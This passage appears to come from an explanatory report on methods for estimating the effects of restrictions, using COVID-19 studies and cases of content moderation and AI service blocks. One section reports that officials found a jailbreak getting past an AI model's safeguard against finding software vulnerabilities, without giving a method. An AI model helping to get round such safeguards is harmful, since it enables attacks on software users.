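With a slightly different estimator, Feng and Bilinski found 48 extra cases over 15 weeks (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 57). When they used logarithms, the estimate fell to 13, with an interval from −31 to 47. But over the first five weeks the two versions gave similar estimates, 8.6 and 6.9 extra cases, and both intervals excluded zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for a small early effect than for the total of 45. Only two districts, Boston and Chelsea, kept their mandates, so anything else that set them apart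 that spring could also have affected either estimate.

The second study concerned Kansas, where 15 counties initially adopted a state mask order of July 2020. These are the new estimates of how much the order changed cases per 100,000 residents:

| Outcome | Change in cases | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | −22 | −28 to −15 |
| Logarithm of new cases | −55 | −101 to −19 |
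| Growth in the logarithm | −10 | −2,140 to 25 |
| Logarithm of the reproduction number | −6 | −22 to 8 |
| Logarithm of the contact rate | −11 | −36 to 3 |

All five estimates suggest that masks helped, but the largest is nine times the smallest. The comparison of case counts has the narrowest interval and the least believable assumptions. Immunity was a concern in Kansas because the estimated share of people still susceptible fell by about 40 percent in two of the counties during the study.

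### Many places and many dates

Researchers who study dozens of places with different start dates usually estimate a two-way fixed effects regression:

outcome = constant for each place + constant for each date + τD + controls.

D equals 1 while a place has the restriction and 0 otherwise, and τ is the estimated effect. The first constant is meant to account for lasting differences between places, and the second is meant to account for events that affect every place alike.

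Gauthier objects that a lasting difference in contact rates between places produces a gap in cases that changes throughout the epidemic, so a single number per place cannot capture it. Ordinary control variables have the same weakness. Population density, for instance, may affect cases more in the sixth week than in the first.

The restriction's effect on cases also compounds with each round of transmission, but the regression assumes a constant τ. When start dates are staggered, the regression uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. If the effect of the early adopters' restrictions is still growing each week, the late adopters' restrictions look less effective than they are.

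Gauthier simulated 100 regions under favourable conditions. Measures began on random dates, the authorities detected every infection, no infections crossed borders, and there was no random noise. The regression on the logarithm of cases still estimated that a measure with no effect increased cases by a statistically significant 8 percent or so. When the measure reduced the contact rate by 10 percent, the regression on growth rates estimated a reduction of only 0.9 percent.

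An event study, which estimates a separate effect for each period since the measure began, did much better at estimating the immediate effect, giving a 10 percent reduction in transmission with either logarithms or growth rates. But its estimates of how many people would have caught the virus without the measure were typically off by about 95,000 per region with logarithms and 210,000 with growth rates, in regions of 100,000 to a million people. So an event study may estimate the immediate change in transmission well but be useless for counting prevented infections.

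*Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates* re-examines studies of how policies affected social distancing. Adding control variables one at a time, which is the standard check, hardly changed the results of two-way fixed effects regressions. But small changes to the outcome variable or its scale produced large and sometimes contradictory changes in the estimates.

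### How many published studies passed basic checks?

In their design guide, Haber and colleagues distinguish ordinary difference-in-differences from a comparative interrupted time series, which also models each group's earlier trend. The second design can allow for different growth rates if those rates would have stayed constant without the restriction. In either design, a second policy that affects both groups equally does not bias the comparison. The comparison fails if only the restricted places also close their schools, or if people there become more worried than people elsewhere.

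The same group applied the guide to published research in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2021). Their November 2020 search found 36 peer-reviewed studies that estimated the effect of a policy on COVID-19 outcomes, none of which was a randomised trial. They set aside nine simple before-and-after or one-time comparisons as unsuitable, and three reviewers assessed each of the other 27.

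Twenty of the 27 studies adequately showed their data over time, and 19 allowed a reasonable delay between policy and effect. Only five justified the shape of the trend they assumed, and only three dealt adequately with other changes at the same time. The reviewers considered four studies appropriate overall, and one passed all four checks.

These were minimum standards, so a study that passed could still be unreliable. A policy could also be effective even if the study of it failed. Haber and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to circumstances, since governments adopted many measures at once while behaviour was changing. Larger reviews haven't resolved the uncertainty. In *The effects of public health and social measures (PHSM)*, Fadlallah, El-Jardali and colleagues summarised existing systematic reviews and found mostly low-certainty evidence that such measures, especially in combination,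 may reduce transmission.

### When a hidden influence changes over time

Ordinary difference-in-differences allows a hidden influence on the outcome only if its effect stays constant. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) relax this condition in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*. They assume that people who are alike in recorded and hidden characteristics would have had the same trend in either group. They adjust for the hidden characteristics using two proxies, which are recorded variables related to those characteristics.

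Suppose a provider restricts a group of accounts in which 60 percent of users are determined abusers, compared with 20 percent in an unrestricted group. Even without the restriction, each determined abuser would commit 10 more violations a month than before, and other users' behaviour would not change. Monthly violations per account would therefore rise by 6 in the first group and 2 in the second. Difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the 4 extra violations per account to the restriction.

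The provider can't see which accounts belong to determined abusers, but it can see which accounts use an unrelated feature heavily. Suppose 80 percent of determined abusers are heavy users of that feature, compared with 30 percent of others. If the analyst gives each heavy user a score of 14 and everyone else −6, the average score is 10 among determined abusers and 0 among the others, which matches their true trends. In the restricted group, 60 percent of accounts are heavy users, so the average score is 0.6 × 14 − 0.4 × 6 = 6, which is the group's true trend.

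We use the second proxy to find the two scores. Suppose that among the unrestricted accounts that took part in an old, unrelated test, 50 percent are heavy users and violations rose by 4. Among the other unrestricted accounts, 35 percent are heavy users and violations rose by 1. The only scores that fit both subgroups are 14 for heavy users and −6 for everyone else.

The method requires that, except through determination, use of the feature is unrelated to which group an account belongs to, and participation in the test is unrelated to the trend in violations. Park and colleagues suggest similar proxies for online experiments, but they designed the method to extend clinical trials and tested it on simulated data, some of it based on an Alzheimer's trial. The method also assumes no interference, so it does not allow for contagion or for abusers who switch to unrestricted accounts.

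### Synthetic control

If no single unrestricted place resembles the restricted one, a weighted average of several might. In the synthetic control method, the analyst chooses weights that are zero or more and add up to one, so that the average matches the restricted place's history before the restriction as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the restricted place and this average after the restriction begins.

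When cases grow exponentially, a comparison group that matches the restricted region before the restriction can still be misleading. Suppose the restriction does nothing, and cases in the restricted region grow by 50 percent a week, from 100 to 150 in the week before it starts. Cases in one unrestricted region double each week, from 100 to 200, and cases in another stay at 100. The average of the two unrestricted regions also rises from 100 to 150. But three weeks later that average is 850, because the fast-growing region increasingly dominates it, while the restricted region has 506 cases. The restriction therefore appears to have prevented 40 percent of cases. Matching logarithms of cases would avoid this error while growth rates stay constant, but not once immunity or caution changes them.

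When rising cases trigger restrictions, the place with the worst outbreak may restrict first. No weighted average of the other places can then match its case counts, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest member.

Yang (2021), in *Does city lockdown prevent the spread of COVID-19?*, built a synthetic Wuhan from 278 other Chinese cities. Wuhan locked down on 23 January 2020. The data end on 1 February because most of the other cities began imposing their own restrictions the next day. Yang could match travel records from 1 to 22 January. The lockdown reduced travel into the city by about 60 percent and out of it by about 50 percent. These results are fairly convincing because a travel ban affects travel at once.

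The results for cases are much weaker. Most cities had no case data before 20 January, so Yang had only three days of growth rates to match. New cases on those days grew by 30, 41 and 16 percent in Wuhan and by 30, 42 and 17 percent in the synthetic city. Matching three numbers is weak evidence that the synthetic city would have followed Wuhan's epidemic, because there were 278 cities to choose from. Beijing had a weight of 36 percent, and about 270 cities with tiny weights made up more than half of the total.

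Yang reports that growth in new cases fell by around half within four days of the lockdown and then jumped on the fifth. Most of the infections the lockdown prevented would not have been confirmed within four days. The growth rate had also fallen from 41 to 16 percent before the lockdown began. So the early decline probably reflects testing, reporting or earlier changes in behaviour more than the lockdown.

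The lockdown may also have protected the cities in the comparison group. Fang and colleagues, whom Yang cites, used difference-in-differences to estimate that 347 cities outside Wuhan's province would have had 65 percent more cases without the lockdown. If so, the comparison understated the benefit. Researchers who apply the method to online harms, such as forums for sharing deepfakes, face the same problem if users move between sites.

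### Inferring effects from timing across countries

Almost every European government imposed restrictions in March 2020, which left few unrestricted countries for comparison. Some researchers used epidemic models to infer each measure's effect from when transmission fell in different countries. The best-known model is by Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who studied 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020. They distinguished five measures: encouraging social distancing, requiring ill people to isolate, closing schools, banning public events, and complete lockdown.

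*A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* describes how researchers estimated each country's reproduction number over time by working backwards from death counts, which they considered more reliable than case counts. They then used a model to attribute changes in that number to the measures in force. To estimate how many deaths the measures had prevented, they compared actual deaths with the deaths expected if no measures had reduced transmission.

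*The coronavirus response* reports that the measures together prevented 3.1 million deaths (95 percent credible interval 2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown alone reduced transmission by 81 percent (75 to 87). These two results attracted the most attention. The Belgian state later used the study in legal proceedings to defend its policy, which it said had saved 120,000 lives.

The total of 3.1 million depends on the Imperial researchers' stated assumption, which Gauthier quotes, that transmission changed as an immediate response to the measures, not because of "broader gradual changes in behaviour". If people would have become more careful anyway, the total is too high.

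Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) raised a further objection to the lockdown estimate in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, arguing that the data could not separate the measures' effects. They reran the model with small, plausible changes to how the measures were defined and found that the share of the effect attributed to each measure could change substantially. The original paper acknowledged that the measures came too close together to identify the effects of any except lockdown, for which it gave a precise figure. Soltesz and colleagues found the basis for that exception unclear.

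Suppose a country closes its schools, locks down three days later, and sees its reproduction number fall from 3.2 to 0.8, a quarter of its earlier value. Each measure could have halved transmission (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), or the school closure could have reduced it by 10 percent and the lockdown by 72 percent (0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25). The two explanations imply different numbers of infections only for the three days between the measures. Because the time from infection to death varies by weeks, the death curves are almost the same. A Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, can still produce a narrow interval for each measure, but those intervals then depend heavily on the prior assumptions.

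Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) published a reply in the same volume of *Nature*. In *Bhatt, Ferguson, Flaxman, Gandy, Mishra, and Scott's reply to the discussion* (2023), several of them called identifiability a very important issue and wrote that it would arise in both Bayesian and non-Bayesian models. This is right, but it does not justify the figure of 81 percent.

Other evidence on timing offers limited support for lockdowns. According to *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, the reproduction number was significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries and significantly below 1 in Germany and Denmark. So in most countries, caution and earlier measures had not yet brought the epidemic under control. But a reproduction number of 1.5 that has been falling for two weeks may soon drop below 1 without a lockdown,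 so the finding does not show that lockdowns were necessary.

Using more countries can help separate the effects of the measures, because governments adopted them in different orders. Brauner and colleagues studied 41 countries and found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people, and closing businesses with face-to-face contact each reduced transmission considerably. Stay-at-home orders added little once these measures were in place. That is hard to reconcile with an 81 percent effect of lockdown alone, unless "lockdown" includes the other closures. Later comparisons of such models found that the Imperial model was highly sensitive to its assumptions. But the different orders don't separate the effects of the measures from that of voluntary caution if residents became more careful in the same weeks that their governments acted.

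## Restrictions whose timing the outbreak did not set

The methods described so far correct for the influence of harm on restrictions. Another approach uses changes in restrictions or behaviour that harm did not cause. For example, a rainy weekend keeps people at home whether or not a virus is spreading, and a regulator may block a chatbot over its handling of personal data when misuse is no higher than usual.

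The simultaneity equations, Y = bR + u for harm and R = cY + v for the restriction, show why this helps. Here v covers every reason for restricting other than harm. Suppose the analyst can observe one of those reasons, Z, and that Z is unrelated to u and to the rest of v. Then a one-unit rise in Z changes the restriction by 1/(1 − bc) and harm by b/(1 − bc). Dividing the change in harm by the change in the restriction gives b, whatever the value of c. With b = −0.5 and c = 1, the restriction rises by 0.67 and harm falls by 0.33, so the ratio is −0.5. The least-squares slope in the same example was +0.25.

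### Instruments

Z is an instrument, which has to meet two conditions: it shifts the restriction or behaviour under study, and it has no other connection with the outcome. The estimated effect is

(change in outcome per unit of instrument) / (change in behaviour per unit of instrument).

Researchers can use data to check whether an instrument meets the first condition, but they must rely largely on judgement for the second, which official orders usually fail.

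Shenoy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *God is in the rain*, used rainfall in 1,951 American counties on the last weekend before each state's lockdown in spring 2020. People could still choose to go out that weekend, and fewer did where it rained. The researchers compared counties within the same state and adjusted for temperature and each county's usual rainfall at that time of year, so that only unexpected rain counted.

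Each unit of rain, on a roughly logarithmic scale, lowered the share of people leaving home by 0.434 percentage points. It also lowered total cases two weeks after the lockdown by 6.75 per 100,000 residents. The ratio is

−6.75 / −0.434 ≈ 15.6,

so each extra percentage point of people leaving home added about 16 cases per 100,000. This version is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Adjusting for each county's earlier cases gives 14.5 (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 24), as well as 1.4 extra deaths. The average county had 58 cases per 100,000 at that point. Most of the effect came from a few large outbreaks. An ordinary regression had the wrong sign, with more infections where more people stayed at home.

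Rain could affect infections other than by keeping people at home. People who go out in the rain may choose a restaurant over a park, which would make staying at home look less useful than it is. Shenoy and colleagues checked for this and found that visits to small indoor venues and large indoor gatherings both declined when it rained. Rain also reduced the share of people in a county who had come from elsewhere. If visitors bring infections, their absence accounts for some of the benefit, and the estimate overstates the effect of residents staying at home.

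Even a small violation matters because the formula divides by a small number. If the shortage of visitors prevented one case per 100,000 for each unit of rain, the estimate would be too high by 1/0.434, or 2.3 cases. The condition is also easier to defend for one weekend than for longer periods. *COVID-19 vaccination and unemployment risk* uses rainfall as an instrument for monthly mobility in 107 Italian provinces from March to October 2020. Over months, rain may coincide with seasonal changes in the time people spend indoors.

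The rainfall estimate applies to people whose plans depend on the weather. Many of them were probably heading outdoors, where the risk was low, so Shenoy and colleagues expect the average effect of staying at home to be larger. The estimate also measures the effect of staying at home for one more weekend, whatever the reason, and not the effect of an official order.

Glaeser, Gorback and Redding (2022), in *How much does COVID-19 increase with mobility?*, instead used the shares of residents in essential jobs and in jobs that people can do from home as instruments for mobility. In an ordinary comparison of zip codes in New York and four other American cities, total cases per resident fell by 19 percent for every 10-point fall in mobility. With the instruments, they fell by 25 percent. Following New York's zip codes from week to week gave an estimate of 30 percent.

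We would expect the rise from 19 to 25 percent if residents of badly hit areas had cut back their travel, which would hide part of its effect in the ordinary comparison. But a violation of the second condition could produce the same rise. Neighbourhoods with many essential workers may also have more crowded homes, and a nurse's trip to work is riskier than a trip to a park. If 10 points of extra travel raised cases by 15 percent, and crowded homes in the same neighbourhoods raised them by another 10 percent, the instrumental estimate of travel's effect would be the combined 27 percent.

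Alipour, Fadinger and Schymik (2020) found fewer infections in German counties with more jobs suited to working from home, which supports the general result. Those counties also had fewer workers on short-time work, a scheme of reduced hours. So the mix of jobs affected more than travel, and some of its other effects could also have influenced infections. Rainfall is the more convincing instrument, although its estimate is less precise.

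### Thresholds

A strict trigger removes the overlap that weighting and the g-formula need, but regression discontinuity uses such a trigger by comparing places just above the threshold with places just below it.

Suppose a government closes restaurants in every region that reports at least 100 new cases per 100,000 residents in a week. Regions at 99 and 101 are nearly identical, and chance largely determines which of them has to close its restaurants. If weekly cases grow by 50 percent over the next two weeks without the closure and by 20 percent with it, regions just below the threshold will reach about 150 and regions just above it about 120. For regions near the threshold, the closure therefore reduces weekly cases by about 30 per 100,000 residents.

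The key assumption is that everything else affecting later cases changes smoothly at the threshold. Momentum and regression to the mean then cause little bias, because they affect regions at 99 and 101 almost equally. Few regions will be that close, so analysts include some that are further away and fit a line on each side of the threshold. A wider range provides more data but makes the result depend more on the shape of the lines.

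The estimate applies only near the threshold. At 300 cases, the closure might do more good because infected diners are more common, or less because frightened residents have already stopped eating out. Every region with 300 cases is restricted, so none can serve as a comparison. The method also needs many places near the threshold, so Los Angeles County's rule would not have been enough on its own because it applied to only one county.

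Officials often have discretion over closures. Suppose they exempt half of the regions just above the threshold of 100 because the outbreaks there are confined to a single factory. The analyst can still compare all regions just above the threshold with all regions just below it, and divide the difference in later cases by the difference in the probability of closure. Comparing closed regions with open ones would be unfair, since the exempt regions were in less danger. If later cases are 15 lower above the threshold and closure is 50 percentage points more likely, the effect of closure is −15/0.5 = −30. This method is a fuzzy regression discontinuity, with crossing the threshold as the instrument. The result applies to regions that closed because they crossed the threshold.

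The method fails if officials choose which side of the threshold a region is on. A mayor who wants to keep restaurants open could reduce testing so that the region reports 98 cases instead of 110. Regions just below the threshold would then have larger outbreaks than their counts suggest, which would make the closure look more effective than it is. If the mayor kept testing low, later counts would also be too low, and the closure could look less effective than it is. An unusually large number of regions at 97 to 99 would suggest this kind of manipulation.

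As in an interrupted time series, the analyst also cannot separate the closure's effect from that of anything else that changes at the same point, such as residents' fear when their region turns red on the official map.

### Facebook's automatic deletions

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the fuzzy design to 412 million Facebook comments by 1.3 million American adults from June to August 2022. A classifier (a program that sorts content) scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who wrote them.

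The trigger was therefore the score of a single comment, not the amount of abuse on Facebook. The researchers compared comments within 0.05 of a threshold, giving more weight to the closest ones. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everyone else would still be misleading, because people who write threatening comments are more likely to do so again. The design is fuzzy because a comment below the threshold could be deleted because of user reports, and other systems could protect one above it.

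Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.117 per person (95 percent confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151). People just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so this is a reduction of about half. Deletion also reduced posting, but only by about a third (4.6 fewer posts and comments, compared with an average of 13). After 28 days the researchers could no longer detect a reduction in posting, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained.

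In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, deleting a comment also led to 0.88 fewer hidden or deleted comments by other users. Longer threads showed no clear effect. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour in any comparison, although it did reduce the number of people who saw the comment.

Facebook users don't see their scores, so they would find it harder to stay just below the threshold than a mayor who knows the limit is 100 cases. The method therefore suits this setting better than it suits most epidemic rules. The results don't show what would happen if Facebook changed its thresholds substantially. They also compare deletion with hiding, because comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing could be larger.

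The outcome measure is a weaker part of the study. It counts rule-breaking that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved. The reduction among other people in the thread is harder to explain this way, since Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything.

### Norway's gym trial

Random assignment makes the decision to restrict independent of harm. If a lottery decides who may use a gym, the people admitted and the people excluded should be alike on average in caution, health and exposure to the virus.

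Norway closed its gyms on 12 March 2020. From late May to mid-June, five Oslo gyms reopened to randomly chosen members under distance and hygiene rules. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway*, gave 1,896 people access and kept 1,868 out. All were under about 65 and free of the main risk factors for severe illness. About 82 percent of those with access trained at least once, and 39 percent trained six times or more.

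After two weeks, 3,016 participants returned a test. The only participant who tested positive had gym access, so the infection rate was 0.053 percentage points higher in that group (95 percent confidence interval −0.050 to 0.156). That person had not been to the gym before the day of the test and had probably caught the virus at work. The researchers had decided in advance that any difference below 1 percentage point was acceptable, and concluded that training did not increase the risk of infection under these conditions.

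The researchers had expected about 1 percent of each group, or some 17 people, to test positive. But Oslo recorded only 105 new cases among 690,000 residents in those two weeks, a rate of 0.015 percent. At that rate, the 1,682 people tested in the group with access would have included about a quarter of a case. The upper end of the confidence interval is ten times the city's recorded rate, and the acceptable difference of 1 percentage point is more than sixty times that rate, so a gym could have greatly increased its members' risk and still passed the test. Testing everyone finds infections that the city's figures miss, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

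Antibody tests a month after the start found past infections in 0.8 percent of tested people with gym access and 2.4 percent of those without. Chance or a difference in who returned the tests is a more likely explanation than gym access preventing infections. Only people who returned the first test received an antibody kit, and 89 percent of those with access had returned it, compared with 71 percent of those without. Nobody had tested participants for antibodies at the start, so some of these infections may have been months old.

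Valberg, Gran and colleagues (2022), in *Letter to the editor regarding “Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway”*, argue that randomisation has no real value when so few people are infectious. They also object that the trial ignored interference. People who train together can infect each other, and someone infected at a gym can infect a participant without access, which would make the two groups look more alike. Researchers can also learn little about opening every gym in the country from opening five to selected members. In a published reply, the original researchers agreed that incidence was low but noted that nobody planning a trial can control future incidence.

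The critics are right that the trial shows only that reopening gyms with precautions was safe enough for these members in Oslo that June, mostly because there was so little virus to catch. It provides almost no evidence about gyms during a large outbreak, which is when governments close them.

### Warning messages on the dark web

Rare outcomes are less of a problem for online services with many users. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches containing any of 1,281 terms that it associates with child sexual abuse material, and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. A single banned search triggers the warning, regardless of the total number of such searches.

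From 1 September to 9 November 2025, Ahmia rotated nine messages, one per day. On every tenth day it instead chose a message at random for each warning, and those seven days produced 162,873 warnings. People clicked on the link after 12.2 percent of warnings with the neutral message, which described the programme. The other eight messages all had higher click rates. The most successful one stressed that searching for such material adds to the harm done to children. It raised the odds of a click by 76 percent (95 percent confidence interval 66 to 86), which implies a click rate of roughly 20 percent.

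The experiment also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The click rate rose from 8.7 percent before the campaign to 15.7 percent during it, but Ahmia redesigned the warning page at the same time. Even the neutral message had a click rate of 12.2 percent, so about half of the increase may be due to the new layout, or to something else that changed in September, rather than to more persuasive wording.

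The evidence on banned searches is weaker. The researchers found no detectable change when the campaign began (odds ratio 0.92, 95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), and no difference between messages. Ahmia does not track users, so nobody could tell whether a person who saw a particular message searched again. The researchers therefore relied on the fixed rotation of messages and the trend before the campaign to compare search rates. Each negatively worded message ran the day before the positive one on the same theme, so any effect that lasted overnight would make the difference between them harder to detect.

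Ahmia randomised the wording of its warning but blocked every banned search. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about which warning sends more people to a help page, but not about whether blocking searches or showing a warning reduces abuse.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Some restrictions on AI services began for reasons other than misuse. Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The timing did not depend on a wave of misuse or a change in how much Italians used the service.

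Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the effect on programmers by comparing 1,786 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using difference-in-differences. On the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian user with an organisational affiliation released software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 2.4 percent, which they describe as a fall in output of around 50 percent. The fall had disappeared by the third working day.

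That headline overstates the evidence. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. The researchers found no clear effect on three other measures of these users' activity, or on any measure for users without an affiliation. A fall of half is also implausibly large. If half of all releases came from people who used ChatGPT, those people would have had to stop releasing software altogether. The block also began in the week before Easter, when holiday habits may differ between countries. The block probably disrupted some programmers' work, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

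The evidence that people got around the block is better. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 10 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated both changes with a form of synthetic control based on other EU countries.

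Circumvention makes the comparison understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. If half of Italy's users kept their access through a VPN, the effect of losing ChatGPT would be twice the effect of the block, by the ratio formula for instruments. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, uses only the first week to limit this problem. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so even that week probably includes a good deal of circumvention. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, so the comparison estimates the effect of losing ChatGPT rather than of losing all AI help with code.

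These studies measured programmers' work, not misuse. A researcher could use the same dates to test whether, say, phishing emails in Italian became less common. The timing would be unrelated to misuse, but determined fraudsters may have been among the first to use a VPN.

### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, says the government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard that stops people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's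 newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also says that officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied with the US order, and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and was working to restore access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

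A suspected weakness triggered the order, so past misuse did not set its date as case counts did in Los Angeles. But officials presumably acted because they expected attackers to use the jailbreak, so the timing may still be related to harm. If they were right, a before-and-after comparison would understate the order's benefit, as it did for the provider that restricted access before an election.

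Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone at once, after only three days of normal use, which also removed the most obvious comparison group. If only foreign nationals had lost access, an analyst could have compared their misuse with that of American users, although foreign attackers might have borrowed American accounts. Attacks that used the two models through Anthropic's service would have stopped almost by definition once everyone lost access.

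The Reuters report, published within a day of the order, does not estimate the order's effect on attacks. An estimate would need data from outside Anthropic, because the company's other models remained available and, by its account, rival models were similarly good at finding minor bugs. One could compare the kinds of attack that Fable 5 made much easier with kinds it did not, before and after 12 June. But three days is a very short baseline, and attackers may have needed longer to learn what the model could do.

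## Reported harm and actual harm

The studies described so far measured harm by what someone had recorded, such as confirmed cases, deleted comments or user reports. A restriction can change how much harm people record as well as how much occurs. Let H be the true number of incidents in a period and d the detection rate, the share of them that people find and count. The recorded count is

C = d × H,

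and the change from the period before a restriction (1) to the period after it (2) is

C₂/C₁ = (d₂/d₁) × (H₂/H₁).

Suppose an AI service has 1,000 cases of misuse a month and 10 percent are reported, so the provider receives 100 reports. It restricts a feature, and misuse falls by 30 percent to 700 cases. But the restriction makes the news, victims learn where to complain, and the share reported doubles to 20 percent. The provider now receives 140 reports, 40 percent more than before (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), even though the restriction worked.

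The detection rate would only have to rise from 10 to 14.3 percent to hide the fall in misuse completely. But if the provider moves some reviewers to other work and the rate falls from 10 to 7 percent, a restriction that had no effect will appear to have prevented 30 percent of misuse.

A low detection rate doesn't distort percentage changes as long as it stays constant. Difference-in-differences on the logarithm of counts also allows for lasting differences in detection between places, because ln C = ln d + ln H. But if the restriction changes detection, neither adjusting for past counts nor random assignment will remove the error. Suppose the provider had restricted the feature in randomly chosen countries, and only newspapers in those countries had covered it. The experiment would correctly find that the restriction raised reports by 40 percent, but we couldn't tell from this whether misuse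 had changed.

Counts also include false alarms, F, so a fuller version is C = dH + F. A provider that makes its software flag conversations more readily will usually increase both d and F.

### Why the detection rate changes

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps an incident must pass before it appears in a public database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record of it survives, someone reports it, the database picks up the report, and the incident fits the database's scope. The detection rate is the product of the shares that pass each step. If half pass each step, the rate is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If publicity then raises the share at two of the steps from 50 to 70 percent, the detection rate nearly doubles (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), so the doubling in the first example is plausible.

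According to the same paper, databases are likely to over-represent dramatic, novel harms to vocal, English-speaking victims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' risk disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Past harm can also change the detection rate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, cites Gao and colleagues' finding that accidents in American commercial aviation help predict later voluntary safety reports. It also cites evidence that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became rarer. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious incident will prompt a provider to tighten access and everyone else to report more. Reports could then rise after the restriction even if the restriction itself did not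 affect anyone's willingness to report.

Over longer periods, the direction is less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that growing public interest brings more AI incidents into the news, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It describes the second effect as probably much larger.

### Alternatives to case counts

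Health authorities expanded testing during 2020 as cases rose. Some researchers, including Chernozhukov and colleagues, controlled for this. Others used measures that depend less on how many people take a test, though most of these respond more slowly than case counts to a change in infections.

| Measure | What it repairs | Remaining weakness | Typical delay after infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positivity, the share of tests that find the virus | Allows for the number of tests | Changes when different people take tests | About the same as for cases |
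| Hospital admissions | Seriously ill people go to hospital even when tests are scarce | Age, vaccination and new variants change how many infected people need a bed | One to two weeks |
| Deaths | Authorities miss a smaller share of deaths than of mild infections | Treatment improves, and small numbers vary by chance | Three to four weeks or more |
| Antibody surveys | Find people who never took a test | Don't date infections precisely, and antibodies fade | Two weeks or more, plus the time to run the survey |

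Suppose a region doubles its tests from 1,000 to 2,000 a week and positive results rise from 100 to 160. Reported cases have risen by 60 percent, but positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, has fallen from 10 to 8 percent. The epidemic may be shrinking, but it may also be growing if the first 1,000 tests went to people with symptoms and many of the added tests went to healthy people who needed one for work. Positivity is available quickly, but it adjusts only for the number of tests, not for who gets them. An official who relies on deaths instead may have to wait a month to learn whether a closure worked.

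### Media reports and mandatory reports of collisions

Few AI harms have an independent count that could serve the same purpose. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies largely on news coverage.

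From January 2019 to February 2025, the database contained at most four self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using first one series and then the other. The results agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent that chance would produce. This test is somewhat harsh. In 54 percent of months the database had no incidents, and those months could never match because companies reported at least one collision every month. In the remaining months, the phases agreed about a third of the time, when chance would give roughly a fifth. (The paper counts 85 months in all,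 although its dates cover only 74.)

The low correlation could reflect chance as well as erratic media attention, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If the database recorded a constant share of collisions, averaging 0.6 a month, and the standard deviation of monthly collisions was half their average, the correlation would still be only about 0.36. The two sources also cover different events, since the database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The comparison therefore can't measure how much the detection rate varied, but it shows that the database's monthly counts are a poor guide to collisions in California.

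### Cruise and Uber

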